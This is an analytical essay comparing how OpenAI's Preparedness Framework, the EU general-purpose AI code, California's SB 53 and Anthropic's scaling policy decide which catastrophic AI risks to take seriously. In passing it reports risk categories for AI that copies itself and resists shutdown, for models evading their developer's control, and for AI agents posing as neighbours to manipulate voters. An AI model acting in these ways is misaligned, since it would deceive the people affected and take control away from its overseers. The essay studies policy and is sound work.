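Kokotajlo asked senators for new rules, but companies that build advanced AI already work under some. Nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster, so these rules need a test for which ones a company must take seriously. OpenAI made plausibility a condition for the risks it watches most closely. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to estimate probabilities, and California's law uses the word "foreseeable".

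### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses mainly on "Tracked Categories", which are AI abilities that the company measures before each major release and prepares safeguards against. An ability is tracked if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from advanced AI to severe harm |
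| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | The same people could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it |

A causal pathway is a short account of how harm could happen. For example, a model helps a biology student correct the mistakes that have stopped him growing a dangerous virus, he releases it, and thousands of people die. OpenAI has to be able to give such an account, but does not have to show that any step is likely. This test is stricter than asking whether anything rules the harm out, because somebody must say how it would happen, but looser than the standard Wiek and colleagues used for Phoenix, which required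 evidence. A pathway with eight uncertain steps passes as easily as one with two, although it is usually much less probable.

OpenAI uses "plausible" in other senses in the same document. The framework covers any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold, a phrase that can only refer to a probability. Staff who apply the rules could therefore disagree about what the word requires, as Dahlman feared judges would.

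Each tracked ability has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can help a novice with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

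Likelihood becomes relevant at the safeguards stage, where OpenAI commits to evaluating how likely severe harm would be with its safeguards working, and to releasing the model only if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It does not specify how small the risk must be. AI Lab Watch complains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

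### What OpenAI left out, and who decides

The 2025 revision tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI previously tracked nuclear and radiological weapons too, but moved them to a lower tier called "Research Categories". It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that a bomb-maker also needs fissile material and special equipment. A pathway to nuclear disaster is easy to describe and nobody doubts that the disaster would be severe, so the category seems to have failed mainly because the risk is hard to measure.

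AI that copies itself and resists shutdown also became a Research Category, because OpenAI thought its accounts of that threat were not mature enough. Persuasion, which the company had tracked before, is on neither list. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its criteria. It did not say which criterion they fail, and it did not call any of these risks implausible.

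The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. A danger nobody has thought of cannot have an identified pathway. OpenAI's earlier framework included a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns", whereas the 2025 version relies on periodic reviews of its categories.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the accounts of each threat. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and can accept any remaining risk or act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. NanoFutures also picked its own certifiers, but that project lost only a tattoo to a strict verdict,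 while a strict verdict at OpenAI could delay a product.

### Scenarios and estimates in the European code

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter expected those duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a company that signs must take each model through these steps:

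1. Identify the "systemic risks", large-scale risks that come from the most capable models.
2. Write scenarios in which each risk might materialise.
3. Model the pathways by which that could happen, and test the model's abilities.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.

The company must always assess four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. It therefore works out causal pathways for the four after accepting that they need assessing, whereas OpenAI requires a pathway before it includes a risk at all.

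The scenarios are used to make estimates, whereas Shell's planners offered theirs instead of estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies should also use what they learn from modelling to design better tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance because companies often overlook modelling. However, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) credits Anthropic with mapping plausible catastrophic scenarios, including who might attack and how.

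A company may estimate a risk in numbers, such as "1–3 percent" beside a range of damage in euros, or in words, calling the probability "unlikely" and the damage "high". It may also just give the risk a score of "moderate". It must define its danger levels by what the model can do, and may also include risk estimates in them. It must take its estimates into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the drafters set no maximum probability.

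For each risk with defined danger levels, the code requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have already reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at a meeting of the code's signatories considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry view. Within a few years, anyone with access to these forecasts will be able to check how accurate they were.

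### "Foreseeable" in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, that September. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

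- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The legislators did not define "foreseeable" or "material", and they did not set a probability. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

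Negligence law generally requires people to guard against "foreseeable" harms, meaning those a reasonable person would foresee. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand addressed how much care is enough, suggesting that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. By that rule, a harm can be foreseeable and still too unlikely to justify an expensive precaution.

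### An election campaign under the three texts

Suppose a political consultancy uses AI agents to talk privately with two million undecided voters. The agents pose as neighbours, adjust their arguments to each person, and swing a close national election.

| Question | OpenAI's 2025 criteria | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the story credible enough? | Yes, since the pathway is easy to describe | The company must assess manipulation anyway | Probably foreseeable |
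| Is it the right kind of harm? | Probably not, unless the result leads to mass deaths or enormous losses | Yes | No, since it fits none of the three routes |
| Must the company estimate its probability? | No | Yes, at least in words | No |
| What follows? | Usage rules and monitoring, outside the framework | Scenarios, tests, estimates and measurable danger levels | No duty under this law |

The three texts treat this risk differently mainly because they cover different harms. The story would probably pass any of the plausibility tests, so a stricter or looser definition of "plausible" would change little. If the agents instead attacked hospital computers without supervision and 200 patients died, California's definition would cover the attack. The deaths alone would still fall short of OpenAI's severity standard, although OpenAI tracks cyberattacks because larger ones could meet it.

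OpenAI has had to work with all three texts at once. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the European code and SB 53, but called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document includes harmful manipulation again because it is on the European list. OpenAI says it now estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three listed risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The document describes three danger levels for each of the other risks and none for manipulation.

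The company argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is partly convincing, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how many accounts they run. But the company still needs an estimate of the risk to judge how much monitoring is enough.

### Anthropic acts on an expectation

A company can also act on a danger before its tests find one. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement to a revised share-sale filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic wrote that it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude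 Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

These statements are compatible because there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The other concerns the company's overall pace, and has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace.
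- It is plausible that AI's own work on the research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and not just more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy sets a low standard for showing that AI caused a speed-up and a higher one for showing where the trend is heading. This is sensible, since proving how much of the speed-up came from AI could take years.

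The choice between plausibility and probability could have changed when Anthropic met the threshold. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and calculated from private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic would therefore have met the threshold almost four months before it announced this if the rule required only a plausible crossing, but not in July if the rule required a probability above one half.

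The best argument for acting on expectations is that measurements arrive late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is for progress to run at five times its 2024 pace for several months. If OpenAI waited four months to be sure, it would already have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's other test, a research agent better than any human scientist, might give an earlier warning.

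Outsiders cannot check an expectation they have not seen. Anthropic redacted material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including forecasts for future models. According to Zinner, Anthropic does not specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose risks early and a commercial reason to seem ahead of its rivals, so the announcement alone is hard to interpret. A statement such as "we think there is a 70 percent chance of a doubling by June 2027" would have revealed few secrets, and later events could have counted against it.

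Anthropic could also accept the risk of being wrong, because meeting the threshold did not require it to stop. Its policy is to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems, and invest in security research and tests of its models' aims. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The steps in its own policy may be worth taking even if a dangerous acceleration is quite unlikely. If the threshold had required a halt, the company would have wanted better evidence and had a strong reason to interpret "expect" more strictly.

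OpenAI used an even lower standard in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is close to the weakest sense of plausibility, in which something is plausible if nothing excludes it. The standard works well as an alarm because a missed warning could be disastrous. But the result depends on how sure the testers want to be. A team that wants to be 99.9 percent sure a model lacks these abilities before ruling them out will sound the alarm much more often than one that is content with 95 percent.

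### The case for a low bar followed by an estimate

Plausibility seems most useful as a first test, followed by a probability estimate, because describing a pathway costs little compared with what missing one can cost. Suppose a company examines 50 pathways at €100,000 each, or €5 million in total. If one of them has a 0.002 probability of causing €10 billion of damage, the expected loss from that pathway is €20 million. The search could easily be worth the money even if the other 49 turned out to pose negligible risks.

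A low bar also helps with dangers that have no precedent. If a company had to show that a new kind of attack was probable before studying it, it might never collect the evidence needed to show that. But without the second step, the company would have no reason to give any story that passes more attention than another.

The estimate can also show where a safeguard would do the most good. Here are invented numbers for the election story.

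| Step | Probability given the steps before it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model can persuade voters well enough | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A group tries it in the next election | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Nobody detects it in time | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| It changes the result | 0.1 | 0.006 |

If better monitoring cut the third number to 0.1, the probability of the whole story would fall by three quarters, from 0.006 to 0.0015, whatever value people put on a fair election.

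Experiments can inform the first number, but the last is mostly a guess. If the last number ranges from 0.01 to 0.3, the overall estimate ranges from 0.0006 to 0.018. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction forecasts also apply here, but less strongly because a company can test at least part of the pathway.

The order of the European steps creates another problem, because companies write scenarios before they estimate probabilities. Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after a similar exercise. A company could reduce this effect by having some estimators work from a bare description of the harm, without reading the scenarios.

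### Can a developer admit or exclude what it likes?

The main objection to a plausibility test with no numerical threshold is that the company applying it can reach whatever answer suits it. Under OpenAI's criteria, the greater danger is that the company will exclude a serious risk on grounds other than plausibility, such as measurability. The company partly controls what is measurable, because it can't measure a danger if it never builds a test for it. OpenAI promises to develop tests for its Research Categories, but those don't include persuasion.

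European companies have less freedom over what to assess, since they can't remove the four listed risks, but they still have considerable freedom over the result. A company can call a risk "unlikely" without saying whether it means a probability of 0.2 or 0.0002, and it writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify those criteria to the EU's AI Office, which sees the full framework. In California, a large developer must publish its framework and explain any material change within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. These rules help outsiders notice when a standard changes, which is useful because companies revise their standards often. Anthropic's version history and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show five versions taking effect between February and July 2026.

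A determined company could evade a numerical threshold by adjusting its estimates. If it had to act on any risk above 1 in 1,000, its staff might put a risk at 0.9 in 1,000 to avoid acting. Regulators in other industries still use numbers. Aircraft designers, for example, must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. These designers can draw on long records of how often parts fail. AI companies have nothing comparable, so an equally precise rule for AI would mostly give a false impression of accuracy.

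A more modest rule would require a company to publish a rough upper limit on a risk's probability, and its reasons for that limit, only when it stopped tracking the risk. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, for example, it could have said that it saw less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of AI persuasion causing harm as severe as its framework requires. Critics could then have argued about wars, riots and stolen elections, and OpenAI would have had to raise the figure or defend it.
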